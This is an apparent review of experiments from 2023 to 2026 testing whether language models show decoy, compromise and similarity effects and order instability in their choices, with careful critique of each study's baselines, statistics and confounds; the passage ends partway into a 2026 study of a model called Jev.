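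The fairest human comparison for a language model that reads a list of prices and ratings is people who read the same list. Decoys affect people's choices most reliably in laboratory experiments that use such lists, so a model that shows a larger effect than supermarket shoppers isn't necessarily more susceptible to decoys than people are.

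## The first decoy experiments on language models, 2023 and 2024

Researchers began testing language models with decoys in 2023. These early experiments used models from GPT-3 to GPT-4o, all of which newer models have since replaced. But the difficulties of designing a fair test are the same for any model.

### Phones, cars and frying pans

Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Instructed to Bias*, adapted the 1982 experiment by Huber, Payne and Puto. In one of their examples, the model chooses between two phones, and a second prompt adds the decoy:

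| Phone | Price | Quality rating |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Competitor | $130 | 40 |
| Target | $350 | 60 |
| Decoy | $438 | 60 |

They wrote four templates and filled them with different prices and ratings for phones, cars, frying pans and properties. This gave 432 prompts with two options and 5,184 with a decoy, covering every order of the options. The target was the cheaper option in some menus and the more expensive one in others.

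The experiment compared models before and after the later stages of training. A base model has only learned to continue text. Instruction tuning trains it on requests paired with good responses, and training on human feedback rewards it for answers people prefer. OpenAI had not released a base version of GPT-4, so GPT-4 served only as a reference.

The bias score is the target's share of choices with a decoy minus its share without one. If a model picks the target in 90% of prompts with a decoy and 70% of those without, the score is 0.20. A positive score violates regularity unless it is due to chance.

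| Model | Training | Score, expensive target | Score, cheap target |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DaVinci (GPT-3) | Base | −0.15 | −0.17 |
| DaVinci-002 | Instructions | −0.13 | −0.08 |
| DaVinci-003 | Instructions and human feedback | −0.02 | 0.08 |
| T5 | Base | 0.02 | −0.15 |
| Flan-T5 | Instructions | −0.18 | 0.20 |
| Mistral-7B | Base | 0.03 | −0.05 |
| Mistral-Instruct | Instructions | 0.24 | −0.03 |
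| GPT-4, after one unrelated example | Includes human feedback | 0.38 | 0.05 |

Itzhak and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning strengthens the decoy effect and that human feedback can strengthen it further. The score rose significantly from the base model to its most heavily tuned version in four of six comparisons. It fell significantly for T5 with expensive targets and hardly changed for Mistral with cheap ones. The evidence on human feedback comes from a single pair of models, DaVinci-002 and DaVinci-003, and OpenAI has not published everything that differs between them.

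The evidence from the other two biases in the study is stronger. One is the certainty effect, a tendency to prefer a sure prize to a risky one that is worth more on average. Its score rose from 0.00 in DaVinci to 0.67 in DaVinci-003.

### When zero is the wrong baseline

DaVinci chose the last option almost every time, whatever it was. Because the prompts covered all orders, the target came last in half of the two-option menus and a third of the three-option menus. A model that always picks the last option therefore scores 1/3 − 1/2, or −0.17, almost exactly DaVinci's score.

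A model that picks at random also scores −0.17, even though it satisfies Luce's axiom. A rise from −0.15 to −0.02 may therefore mean only that the model has started responding to the options' contents and rejecting the decoy, which is an improvement. Only positive scores are good evidence of an attraction effect, and three of the eight scores for tuned models other than GPT-4 are positive.

Flan-T5 has the opposite problem. It picked the more expensive product in nearly 100% of the two-option prompts, so a decoy could hardly raise that share. When the decoy was even more expensive, the model sometimes switched to it, which produced the score of −0.18. Paying more for a product that is no better is a worse mistake than the attraction effect, but the score places Flan-T5 at the unbiased end of the scale.

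The score can also be negative even when the odds have moved towards the target. Suppose the target and competitor start at 50% each, and a decoy then takes 20%, leaving them at 45% and 35%. The score is −0.05, but the log odds of the target over the competitor have risen by 0.25 nats.

The tuned models gave one answer per prompt, and the software always picked the most likely token, so the score depends on how close the original choice was. If the model gives the competitor a probability of 51%, a shift of just over 0.04 nats in log-odds flips the answer, while at 95% it takes more than 2.9 nats. Base models often failed to answer, so the researchers compared the probabilities of the possible answers instead. Itzhak and colleagues acknowledge that part of the difference between base and tuned models could come from this change in method.

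They also acknowledge that the models' training data may have included descriptions of these biases. New products and prices make it unlikely that a model is recalling a particular menu, but it could still recognise the pattern of two good options and a slightly worse copy of one of them. It might then imitate the human choices described in textbooks or avoid their mistake, so it is unclear whether this exposure would strengthen or weaken the decoy effect.

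### Does tuning create the bias or copy it?

If tuning does strengthen the decoy effect, the human-written examples and ratings used in tuning are an obvious possible cause. Itzhak and colleagues suggest that the tuning data may contain similar questions with human answers. Alternatively, the model may have already learned the bias from ordinary text, and tuning may only have made it visible by teaching the model to answer questions.

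Three members of the same team, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, tested these explanations in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025). They took two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, and tuned each on both models' instruction data. Models with the same pretraining had more similar biases than models tuned on the same data, which is evidence against the instruction data being the main source of bias.

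They measured this with a silhouette score, which approaches 1 when groups are tight and well separated. Across 32 biases, grouping the models by pretraining scored 0.10 and grouping them by instruction data scored 0.03, compared with 0.01 for random groups. The models therefore clustered more by pretraining than by instruction data, though a score of 0.10 means the groups overlap heavily. Versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had tuned showed the same pattern.

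The 32 biases did not include the decoy effect, so its origin is still unknown. The experiment also suggests that the 2023 scores may partly reflect chance. Tuning OLMo three times on the same data, with only the random seed changed, gave scores for status-quo bias of −0.53, −0.44 and 0.27. A comparison between one base model and one tuned model can't separate the effect of tuning from this random variation.

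Tuning doesn't always increase bias. OLMo's certainty effect went from zero to slightly negative after its original tuning. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) cites Hagendorff and colleagues, who found that intuitive biases in earlier GPT models weakened or disappeared in ChatGPT.

Language models can also copy human biases through human feedback. Developers usually train a reward model to predict which answers people prefer, then train the language model to earn high rewards. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) argues that the reward model learns the biases in people's judgements, and that the language model can then reproduce or amplify them.

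People's judgements can be fragile. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) secretly swapped people's stated preferences between texts, and they failed to notice 91% of the swaps. But neither paper shows that a decoy effect passed from people's judgements to a language model. If raters compare only two answers at a time, no third answer can act as a decoy, so the bias would have to enter another way, such as through example responses that people wrote.

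### Choosing a nurse

Valkanova and Yordanov (2024), in *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions*, moved the experiment from products to job candidates. Their prompt told GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 to act as an experienced and fair recruiter and choose one candidate, replying with a single letter. It described two qualifications as equally important. These were the candidates for a nursing job:

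| Candidate | Clinical decision-making | Patient care |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Target | 3 years | 6 years |
| Competitor | 6 years | 3 years |
| Decoy | 2 years | 5 years |

The other jobs were software developer, welder, house cleaner, mechanical engineer and social psychologist. For the last two, one qualification was a degree instead of a number of years.

GPT-3.5 returned token probabilities, which the researchers averaged over all six orders of the candidates. GPT-4 did not return them, so the researchers sampled 100 answers per order. Adding the decoy raised the target's probability for every job with GPT-3.5. GPT-4 showed the same effect for every job except mechanical engineer, and its average rise was larger.

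Order bias makes these results harder to interpret. When the candidates were listed in a given order, GPT-4 often chose the same one almost every time. In one order for the nursing job, adding the decoy raised the target's probability from nearly zero to nearly one. If every order behaved like this, each order that flipped would move the average by about 17 percentage points. The 600 samples for a menu would then be close to six independent answers, and a significance test that counts them as 600 would overstate how well the result would hold for another wording.

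The order bias probably didn't create the effect, because a model that always chose the same position would pick the target less often from three options than from two. The bias could still distort the size of the effect. Yin, Vardi and Choudhary (2025), in *Fragile Preferences*, found that models choosing among candidates could also favour the middle of a list, a position that a two-option menu doesn't have.

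### A map of decoys

Adding a decoy, or any other option, changes the text of the prompt as well as the menu. In the phone experiment, the published example of a two-option prompt contains the phrase "three phone brands" but then lists only two.

Valkanova and Yordanov ran a further test that largely deals with this problem. They kept the target and competitor fixed and gave the third candidate every possible combination of qualifications. The prompts then differ in little more than the third candidate's description, but the effect varied in a regular way:

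| Third candidate | Effect on the choice between the other two |
| --- | --- |
| Worse than the target only | Favours the target |
| Worse than the competitor only | Favours the competitor |
| Worse than both | Little effect |
| Better than the target only, but without a work permit | Often favours the target, less consistently |

If the extra text alone were responsible, a candidate worse than both others should have had a similar effect to one worse than only the target. It is also hard to explain by wording why the effect reversed when the competitor dominated the decoy. These results are better evidence of an attraction effect than the original comparison between two and three candidates.

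The candidates without work permits are phantom decoys, which the recruiter can see but may not hire, like the unavailable batteries in Simonson's experiment.

The best position for a decoy depended on the type of qualification. When both qualifications were measured in years, the effect was strongest if the decoy was worse than the target on both. When one qualification was a degree, a decoy with the same degree as the target worked best. In the first experiment, the target for the engineering job had a PhD and the decoy had a master's. Giving the decoy a PhD too produced a clear effect in GPT-4, so the model was susceptible to decoys despite the earlier failure to show this.

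GPT-4 responded to decoys over a wider area of the map than GPT-3.5 and showed signs of a compromise effect. For example, the target gained share when the third candidate had 1 year of the first qualification and 8 of the second, which put the target in the middle. The target lost share when the third candidate was the most balanced of the three. Valkanova and Yordanov count this as a compromise effect too, but any attractive new candidate can take share from the others, and random utility models allow this. *A Study of Context Effect in Large Language Models*, by Xie, Huang and Busemeyer, tests several GPT models for compromise, similarity, attraction and repulsion effects.

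### Pronouns and warnings

The researchers varied the candidates' gender by replacing "their" with "his" or "her". The target and competitor always had opposite genders, and the decoy could match either. With GPT-3.5, a decoy helped the target significantly more when it had the same gender as the target. One explanation is that the shared pronoun, though irrelevant to the job, made the two easier to compare.

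The effect differed between men and women. A male target nearly always gained from a decoy of either gender, but for two of the jobs, a less qualified male decoy reduced the female target's chances. GPT-4 showed no significant overall difference, and its results varied by job.

Warning the models about the decoy effect didn't reliably reduce it. The researchers added a long explanation of the effect to the prompt, with a worked example and advice to compare candidates in pairs, ignore dominated ones and take time over the decision. On average, this didn't significantly change the effect for either model. With GPT-4, the warning reduced or reversed the effect for house cleaners and social psychologists, but slightly increased it for the other jobs.

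Six jobs are too few to rule out a modest average benefit. The prompt also required the model to answer with a single letter, so it could not write out the comparisons recommended in the warning. The result is evidence that warnings don't help models that answer immediately, but it is only weak evidence about models that reason first.

Valkanova and Yordanov point out that an applicant could exploit the effect by submitting a second, weaker CV under another name. An employer might also create decoys by accident, for instance by keeping an applicant's old CV on file next to the new one.

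### A comparison with people

In 2024, Jiqun Liu and Jiangen He gave the same prompts to crowdworkers and language models, which neither of the experiments above did. They asked both groups to rate the credibility of online information about COVID-19. The decoy was a more blatant piece of misinformation, which could make a milder piece look credible by contrast. Both groups showed the effect, but it appeared across more topics and conditions in the models. Larger and newer models were better at telling good information from bad, but were also more likely to raise their ratings of misinformation when the decoy was present.

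The experiment measured ratings rather than choices. A reader can rate two articles more highly without changing which one they would pick, so higher ratings don't by themselves violate regularity or constant odds. The experiment supports the broader claim that a worse item nearby can improve a model's assessment of another item.

### Rankings with an option removed

In *Measuring the Inconsistency of Large Language Models in Preferential Ranking*, Zhao, Wang and Peng (2024) tested a condition they call independence from irrelevant alternatives, which in their paper applies to rankings rather than choice probabilities. It requires that if a model ranks four options and then ranks three of them again, those three stay in the same order.

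In one experiment, five models ranked the four answers to each of 1,140 questions from MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects. The models then ranked the remaining three answers after one was removed. A similarity score of 100 means that the order of those three never changed.

| Model | Correct answer removed | Random wrong answer removed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3-70B | 49.7 | 66.3 |
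| Qwen-1.5-72B | 55.5 | 75.2 |
| Qwen-1.5-110B | 57.9 | 74.6 |
| GPT-3.5 | 62.5 | 69.7 |
| GPT-4o | 65.9 | 81.3 |

The absolute scores are hard to interpret because, under the published formula, two unrelated rankings of three options would average at least 67, more than Llama scored in either column. Comparing the columns is more informative. All five models changed their rankings more when the correct answer was removed.

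That is unsurprising for exam questions. Once the correct answer is removed, the model has to rank three wrong ones, and its ranking may not be stable. The correct answer is also hardly an irrelevant alternative, since it can help a model judge the others. Zhao and colleagues accept that questions with right answers are an imperfect test of preferences.

The models were inconsistent even when the options stayed the same. When Zhao and colleagues offered the answers in pairs and swapped their order, GPT-4o kept its preference only 67% of the time, the lowest rate of the five models. When they asked for a ranking of all four answers from worst to best instead of best to worst, the two rankings matched in 45% of cases for GPT-4o and in 28% to 34% for the other models.

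This general instability therefore probably explains some of the changes after an answer was removed. The models ran at temperature zero and gave one ranking per prompt, so a small change in wording could reverse two answers that were nearly tied. To isolate the effect of removing an answer, a researcher would have to check whether it changes rankings more often than changing only the wording or order does.

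## Attraction, compromise and similarity effects in newer models, 2025 and 2026

Experiments published since 2025 have produced mixed evidence on whether language models show the attraction effect. Several GPT models showed it in one experiment, but GPT-4.1 did not when researchers had it imitate 501 real people. The evidence for the similarity effect is clearer. Few researchers have tested the compromise effect.

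### Attraction

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) make the closest comparison with people, in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. A digital twin is a language model that answers as a particular person would. They made each twin by giving GPT-4.1 that person's answers to more than 500 questions about topics such as personality, finances and politics. In one of their 19 studies, 501 people and their twins chose a printer, a television and a phone plan from short descriptions of price and quality.

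Each person and each twin chose from three menus. One had two options, one added a decoy that the target dominated, and one added an option that put the target in the middle. The study used newly written menus, so GPT-4.1 could not have seen them in training. The table, calculated from the published regression coefficients, shows how each added option changed the log-odds of choosing the target instead of anything else on the menu.

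| Added option | People (nats) | Their twins (nats) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dominated decoy | +0.36 | −0.48 (not significant) |
| Option that puts the target in the middle | +0.12 (not significant) | −1.08 |

The attraction effect in people was about the same size as the 0.37 nats found in the 1982 experiment by Huber, Payne and Puto. The estimate for the twins has the opposite sign, with a 95% confidence interval from about −1.03 to 0.07, which excludes an effect as large as the one in people.

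Peng and colleagues see this as a sign that the twins are "hyper-rational". But the twins' odds of choosing the target were also about 17 times as high as people's, so where a person would pick it half the time, a twin would pick it roughly 95% of the time. From there, a shift as large as the human one would raise the target's share only to about 96%, or eight more twins out of 501. Huber, Payne and Puto had warned that decoys don't work on people who already have a strong preference. A decoy that favoured the option the twins seldom chose would have been a better test.

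A twin's choice is GPT-4.1's guess about what a particular person would choose. The twins matched their human counterparts in only 58% of the two-option choices, where chance would give 50%. The result counts against using twins to predict how shoppers respond to decoys, but it is weaker evidence about what GPT-4.1 would choose when not asked to imitate a person.

By contrast, Xie and colleagues tested several GPT models and found attraction, similarity, compromise and repulsion effects in all of them. They measured the effects with what they call "semantic choice probability prompts". If these prompts have the model state its probabilities in words, the stated probabilities could differ from how often the model would actually choose each option.

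The models showed the same kinds of effects as people. But when Xie and colleagues compared maps of how the effects depend on the third option's position relative to the other two, the models' maps differed from the human ones. This comparison is qualitative, so it doesn't show whether the effects were as strong as in people. The models were also sensitive to context when asked for a suggestion or a list of pros and cons, which is closer to how most people use them.

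Models may also show an effect because they recognise a famous experiment. Peng and colleagues suspect this happens with defaults, where people tend to keep whichever option is already selected. Their twins showed a strong default effect in a well-known question about organ donation, but only a small, non-significant one in a question about green electricity, where people showed a large effect. This evidence is only suggestive, because the electricity question also came from a published study and the researchers had changed little more than the company names. Still, a decoy experiment that reuses the beers and cars from 1980s studies can't rule out recognition.

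Decoys also seem to work on models that use a shop's website themselves. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues, 2026) reports that Kevin Bösch, one of its authors, found a decoy effect in such agents in 2025. This finding and the 2024 GPT-4 hiring experiment make it likely that some models show the attraction effect on some menus. No published comparison with people yet gives a typical size for the effect.

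### Compromise

Choices that follow Luce's axiom could produce the twins' compromise result, even though it looks like a strong reversal. The middle option's share can fall simply because a third option takes some of the choices. For example, if the twins start with 94.5% for the target and 5.5% for the competitor, and 10% of them switch to the new option in proportion to those shares, the target drops to 85%. The log-odds of choosing the target over everything else then fall by about 1.1 nats, as much as observed, while the odds of target against competitor stay the same.

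Peng and colleagues conclude that people showed no compromise effect, because the target's share did not rise significantly when it became the middle option. But the effect, as usually defined, only requires the target to gain relative to the competitor. If the target kept its share and anyone chose the new option, those choices must have come from the competitor, so the odds moved towards the target. Testing for the effect in people or models would require comparing the target's share with the competitor's alone.

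The researchers treat response time as a measure of attention. Human participants who took longer to choose did show a significant rise in the target's share, but the researchers found no such pattern for attraction.

Evidence on the compromise effect in language models is thin. Xie and colleagues found the effect in GPT models but reported no sizes, GPT-4 showed signs of it when choosing job candidates in 2024, and the result for the twins can't distinguish a missing effect from ordinary competition. All three studies used OpenAI models that newer ones have since replaced. Peng and colleagues also tried basing their twins on GPT-5, DeepSeek and Gemini 3 Pro, but only to see whether the twins' answers overall came closer to people's, and GPT-4.1 still did best.

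### Similarity and repulsion

The best recent evidence on similarity effects comes from tests of sorting text into categories. *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* tests Jev, a commercial model that returns a probability for each category on a list. The researchers first gave Jev two categories for each text, the correct one and the wrong one it rated most probable, and then added a third.

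Suppose a bank customer writes about a late transfer, and the tempting wrong category is "card not working". The similarity effect predicts that adding "card not accepted" will draw choices mainly from "card not working". On average, adding a category that resembled the wrong answer did raise Jev's odds of choosing the correct answer over the wrong one. The researchers had registered their predictions in advance, and the result rules out the opposite pattern, in which the similar category helps the wrong answer.

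They describe the finding as a similarity effect, not an attraction effect. That description is right for these lists, but it doesn't show that Jev is immune to decoys, because a decoy has to be visibly worse than its target, and a category that merely resembles another is not.

Categories that resembled the correct answer did not detectably lower Jev's odds of choosing it, although the data don't rule out a small effect. Adding a paraphrase of the wrong answer did produce a similarity effect. The paraphrase took most of its share from the original wording and little from the correct answer, much as a blue bus takes passengers from a red one. But it got less than half of the two wordings' combined share, so Jev did not treat them as fully interchangeable.

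Xie and colleagues found similarity effects in GPT models too, so the effect appears in two quite different kinds of system. Repulsion, in which a poor copy lowers the share of the option it resembles, has less support, since theirs is the only one of these experiments to report it. A single decoy can't both raise and lower its target's share, so a model that shows both attraction and repulsion must respond differently to decoys in different positions or on different menus. People do too, as the experiments with olive oil bottles and logos showed.

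### When the third option changes

Some researchers only count how often a change in the menu reverses a model's preference. Counting reversals can't distinguish attraction effects from similarity effects, but it covers more ordinary material than tests with menus designed around a decoy.

Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, had two Llama 3 models rank answers to the same request, as a developer comparing chatbots might. Each model ranked A, B and C, then A, B and D. The researchers counted a reversal if A came above B in one ranking and below it in the other. The two prompts differ less than in tests that add a third option to a pair, because both prompts list three answers, with A and B in the same order.

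| Place of the third answer | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3-70B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| After A and B | 10.5% | 7.1% |
| Before A and B | 17.0% | 13.5% |

Putting the third answer first made reversals considerably more common in both models, possibly because they process text from left to right, so an answer at the top can affect how they represent the two that follow. Similar categories and paraphrases also shifted Jev's odds more at the top of the list than at the bottom.

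The same models gave circular answers about as often as they showed reversals. In pairwise comparisons, Llama-3-8B preferred A to B and B to C but failed to prefer A to C in 10.8% of cases, and Llama-3-70B did so in 7.6%. Some of the reversals may therefore reflect a general instability in close decisions rather than the influence of the third answer.

Reversals were more common when models recommended films. In *Do LLM Recommenders Obey Preference Axioms?*, Upadhyay tested Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and Phi-3.5-mini on scenarios built from MovieLens, a public collection of film ratings.

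| Condition | What it requires | Violations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Transitivity | Preferring A to B and B to C means preferring A to C | 5–13% |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | Adding films does not overturn a choice between others | 30–59% |
| Sen's contraction consistency | The film chosen from a list is still chosen when others are removed | 37–65% |
| Sen's expansion consistency | If two films are both chosen from a short list, a longer list can't give one without the other | 4–6% |

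Upadhyay concludes that the models are much more consistent when they compare pairs than when they choose from larger sets. Random answers to three pairwise questions form a cycle 25% of the time, so the models did far better than chance on transitivity. But if a random chooser picks one of three films and one of the other two is then removed, it switches half the time, and more often with longer lists. The models' rates of 37% to 65% on contraction are therefore not clearly better than chance.

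These rates don't show that the models break Luce's axiom. A model that gives three films equal weight and draws one at random obeys the axiom, yet it violates contraction consistency half the time. The expansion condition, as Sen defines it, can fail only when the chooser picks at least two options from the shorter list, so it may have had few chances to fail.

Films are largely a matter of taste, and many may be nearly tied for a given viewer, while answers to a request often differ plainly in quality. This could explain why the film models reversed themselves much more often than the Llama models that ranked answers.

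The order of the options can change choices more than any of these effects does. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025) compares 17 shopping agents with people. GPT-4.1 Nano favoured the first product by 90 percentage points, while Claude 3.5 Haiku was biased against it by 35. For people, the effect of order was 4 points and not significant. A decoy that moves a product up or down the list could greatly change such models' choices even if they ignored the decoy.

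### Model size and step-by-step reasoning

If decoys work on people because thinking takes effort, larger models, or models that reason before they answer, might resist them. Llama-3-70B did reverse its rankings about 3.5 percentage points less often than Llama-3-8B in both positions, but this compares only two models.

Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026), in *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, ran a larger test with a different kind of context, in which twelve models chose between a standard and a premium version of a product, such as a jar of jam. The prompt described either an indulgent situation, such as buying a treat after earning a small reward, or a practical one, such as an ordinary purchase. All twelve models chose the premium version more often in indulgent situations, on average more than twice as often.

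Larger models weren't consistently more or less sensitive to the situation. Among four Qwen 3 models, the two largest were less sensitive than the two smallest, but Gemma 3 with 27 billion parameters was about three times as sensitive as the version with 4 billion. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, both of which reasoned before answering, were on average more sensitive than the largest Qwen 3 model. Turning on reasoning in the Qwen models didn't reduce their sensitivity, and significantly increased it in two of the four.

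These are not violations of Luce's axiom, because the menu always contains the same two products. They may not be mistakes either, since someone buying a treat may reasonably want better jam. Sun and colleagues took their predictions about people from earlier research and did not ask human shoppers the same questions. The experiment does show that greater size and reasoning don't automatically make a model's choices less dependent on context.

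Two of its other results matter for decoy research. First, one explanation of the attraction effect, that context changes how much people care about price and quality, also predicts that indulgent situations make them less sensitive to price and more sensitive to quality. Only 26% of the combinations of model and cue produced both changes. A model can thus shift its choices as people do without changing the weight it gives to price and quality in the same way, and this may be true of decoys as well. Second, the cues had the most effect when the model was close to indifferent between the products, even when the effect was measured as a difference in logits. A decoy experiment on a lopsided menu, such as the one the twins faced, could therefore miss an effect that would appear on a balanced menu.

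Reasoning can weaken one influence on a model's choices and strengthen another. Halimeh and colleagues had six models shop in a simulated online grocery store, with reasoning either off or set to high. For some agents, one product in each category was already selected. Agents given no nudge picked that product about half the time.

| Model | Picked the preselected product, reasoning off | Reasoning high |
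| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 84% | 48% |
| GPT-5.4 | 84% | 73% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 93% | 88% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92% | 90% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 89% | 88% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 99% |

Across all six models, reasoning roughly halved the odds of picking the preselected product. The effect was strongest in Gemini 3.5 Flash and weaker in GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, while the other three models showed no clear change. When the shop used social influence instead, reasoning raised the odds of picking the promoted product by about 70%, mainly in the smaller models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked it every time in both settings, so reasoning could not increase the effect there.

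In *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* (2026), which uses moral dilemmas with two options, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3-235B were harder to steer when they reasoned first, but DeepSeek V3.2 was easy to steer with or without reasoning.

None of these experiments on reasoning adds a dominated option, so they don't show whether reasoning weakens the attraction effect in current models. Writing out comparisons might lead a model to disregard the decoy, since it has no bearing on the choice between the other two options. Or the model might pick the target because its advantage over the decoy is the easiest reason to give, as some of Simonson's students did when they had to justify their choices.

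## How far one added option moves a model's odds, measured in 2026

In the summer of 2026, Buchanan and Foster had twelve language models choose between investment portfolios, then added a third portfolio that was worse than both of the others. Each menu gave the expected return and the standard deviation, a measure of risk. A menu of three might look like this:

| Portfolio | Expected return | Standard deviation |
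| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 5% | 10% |
| B | 12% | 20% |
| C | 4% | 25% |

An investor could reasonably prefer A or B, but C has a lower return and more risk than either. Under Luce's axiom, adding C should not change the odds of choosing A over B.

Portfolios A and B both dominate C, so C gives no reason to favour one over the other, and this is not a test of the attraction effect. In the 2024 hiring experiment, a candidate worse than both rivals had little effect on the choice between them. But any shift in the odds between A and B, in either direction, violates Luce's axiom.

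The models answered with a single letter, without reasoning first. Buchanan and Foster read the logits of seven open models. They counted sampled answers for the GPT and Claude models and used token probabilities for Gemini. They swapped the positions of the portfolios and corrected for position bias.

### From an index to nats

If D is the change in the log-odds of A against B when C joins the menu, the score for that menu is

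I = 2 / (1 + e^|D|)

A score of 1 means the odds stayed the same. A shift of 0.1 nats gives a score of 0.95, a shift of 0.69 gives 0.67, and a shift of 3 gives 0.09. Solving the formula for |D| gives |D| = ln(2/I − 1), which the table uses to convert each model's average score to a shift.

| Model | Average score | Shift (nats) | Shift (units of utility) | Score for identical portfolios |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
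| Gemma 4 31B | 0.12 | 2.7 | 1.8 | 0.00 |
| GPT-4o | 0.30 | 1.7 | 4.5 | 0.01 |
| Qwen 3 14B | 0.32 | 1.7 | 2.6 | 0.00 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.33 | 1.6 | 6.5 | 0.80 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.50 | 1.1 | 2.8 | 0.07 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.50 | 1.1 | 3.8 | 0.00 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.59 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 0.01 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.64 | 0.7 | 2.4 | 0.01 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.76 | 0.5 | 3.0 | 0.27 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.80 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.00 |
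| Ministral 3 8B | 0.82 | 0.4 | 3.6 | 0.09 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.92 | 0.2 | 4.2 | 0.84 |

The figures in nats are rough because they were converted from an average score, not calculated by averaging the shifts themselves. An average score of 0.50 could mean a shift of 1.1 nats on every menu, or no shift on half the menus and 6 nats on the rest, which averages 3 nats. Because of the formula's shape, the true average shift is never smaller than the converted figure. The score also ignores direction, so it doesn't show whether C tended to help the safer portfolio or the riskier one.

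Buchanan and Foster also sampled only 50 answers per menu from the GPT and Claude models. Suppose a model picks A in all 50 answers to one menu and in 49 of 50 to the other. With the common correction for zero counts, which adds half an answer to each count, that single answer produces a shift of 1.1 nats, as large as the figure for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Sampling noise could therefore explain much of these four models' low scores, but not the open models' scores, since identical prompts give identical logits.

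### Strong preferences and large shifts

Models with strong preferences have more room for large shifts. Buchanan and Foster summarise a portfolio's utility as its expected return minus a penalty for risk, so one unit of utility is worth slightly more than one percentage point of return. An extra unit adds 1.48 nats to Gemma 4's log-odds but 0.04 to Llama 3.1 8B's. The fourth column of the table divides each model's shift by this change in log-odds per unit of utility. On this scale, the added portfolio shifted Llama 3.1 8B, the best scorer, more than twice as much as Gemma 4, the worst.

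The shift in nats measures how much the choice probabilities changed, and the shift in utility measures how large a difference in return would have had the same effect. Ranking models by the index alone therefore partly ranks them by how decisive they are.

In a fine-tuning experiment that supports this, Buchanan and Foster trained three copies of Llama 3.1 8B to have the same attitude to risk, but with log-odds of 1, 2 or 4 nats per unit of utility. Their scores were 0.95, 0.86 and 0.50, equivalent to shifts of 0.10, 0.29 and 1.11 nats. Quadrupling the scale multiplied the shift by about eleven, so the added option moved the log-odds of the more decisive copies further, even relative to their scale.

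Training can also make a model's odds more stable. Some fine-tuned copies learned only the target utilities, while others were also penalized whenever a dominated third portfolio changed the odds. For a more risk-averse target, the score was 0.80 with the penalties and 0.59 without them. For a nearly risk-neutral target, it was 0.95 with them and 0.36 without. In the second case the researchers also used more training data and more passes through it, so the penalties may not explain the whole difference.

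### Consistent rankings, unstable odds

The same twelve models did almost perfectly on two other tests. When one of two portfolios dominated the other, every model was always more likely to pick the better one. When a model preferred A to B and B to C, it nearly always preferred A to C. The lowest rate was 86%, for Claude Haiku 4.5, and four models reached 100%.

These tests are easier to pass because they check only which option is ahead. A model that picks A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90% of the time and A over C 51% of the time passes the transitivity test, although the product rule requires nearly 99% for A over C. A model that answered the last question by coin toss would pass half the time. But the index for added options falls with any change in the odds.

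Both results can therefore be true of one model, and the instability matters more when the choice is close. On menus that traded return against risk, the open models' average gap was 4.2 nats, which gives the favourite a 98.5% chance of being chosen. A shift of 1 nat against the favourite lowers that to 96%, while the same shift turns an even choice into a 73% to 27% split.

### Is it just position bias?

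Buchanan and Foster suspect that violations of the axiom are closely related to position bias. They offered each model two identical portfolios labelled A and B and scored how evenly it chose between them, from 0 (always the same label) to 1 (an even split). Gemma 4 and Qwen 3 14B scored close to 0 on this test and poorly on the test with an added portfolio, while Llama 3.1 8B did well on both.

The other models fit this pattern less well. Gemma 2 chose fairly evenly between identical portfolios, but its odds were among those that moved most when another portfolio was added. Ministral 3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite strongly favoured one label, yet their odds were among the most stable. Across all twelve models, the correlation between the two scores is only 0.24, too weak to establish a link with so few models. Some association is also likely without any causal link, because both scores fall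 as a model's logits grow larger.

Rewording the prompt gives a better test of position bias as a cause, because it changes that bias within a single model. Listing the portfolios in a compact format raised Ministral 3's score for identical portfolios from 0.09 to 0.72, but its score for the added portfolio rose only from 0.82 to 0.86. A different rewording lowered Gemma 2's score for identical portfolios from 0.80 to 0.17, while its score for the added portfolio stayed near 0.33. Position bias is therefore unlikely to be the main cause of the added-portfolio scores in these two models.

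Position mattered most in close decisions. The open models picked the same position before and after the portfolios swapped places in 42% of menus where the two had equal estimated utility, in 14% of menus that traded return against risk, and never when one portfolio dominated the other. Asking four of the models to explain their reasoning before choosing increased their position bias, but Buchanan and Foster did not report how this affected the score for the added portfolio.

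### A test with 299,463 calls

In October 2026, Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju published the larger of the two studies, *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*. They tested Jev, which TypeSafe AI had released in September. Jev can choose from a list or estimate the probability that a statement is true, as AI Engineer's *Jev CEO* (2026) describes. TypeSafe trains it to give calibrated probabilities, so that answers with a probability of 80% are right about 80% of the time.

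The 2,500 test texts were bank customers' messages, requests to a digital assistant and news stories. Below, A is the correct label for a text and B is its strongest wrong rival. The researchers added a third label to each pair and presented the labels in every order. The pre-registered experiments cost less than $7 in fees.

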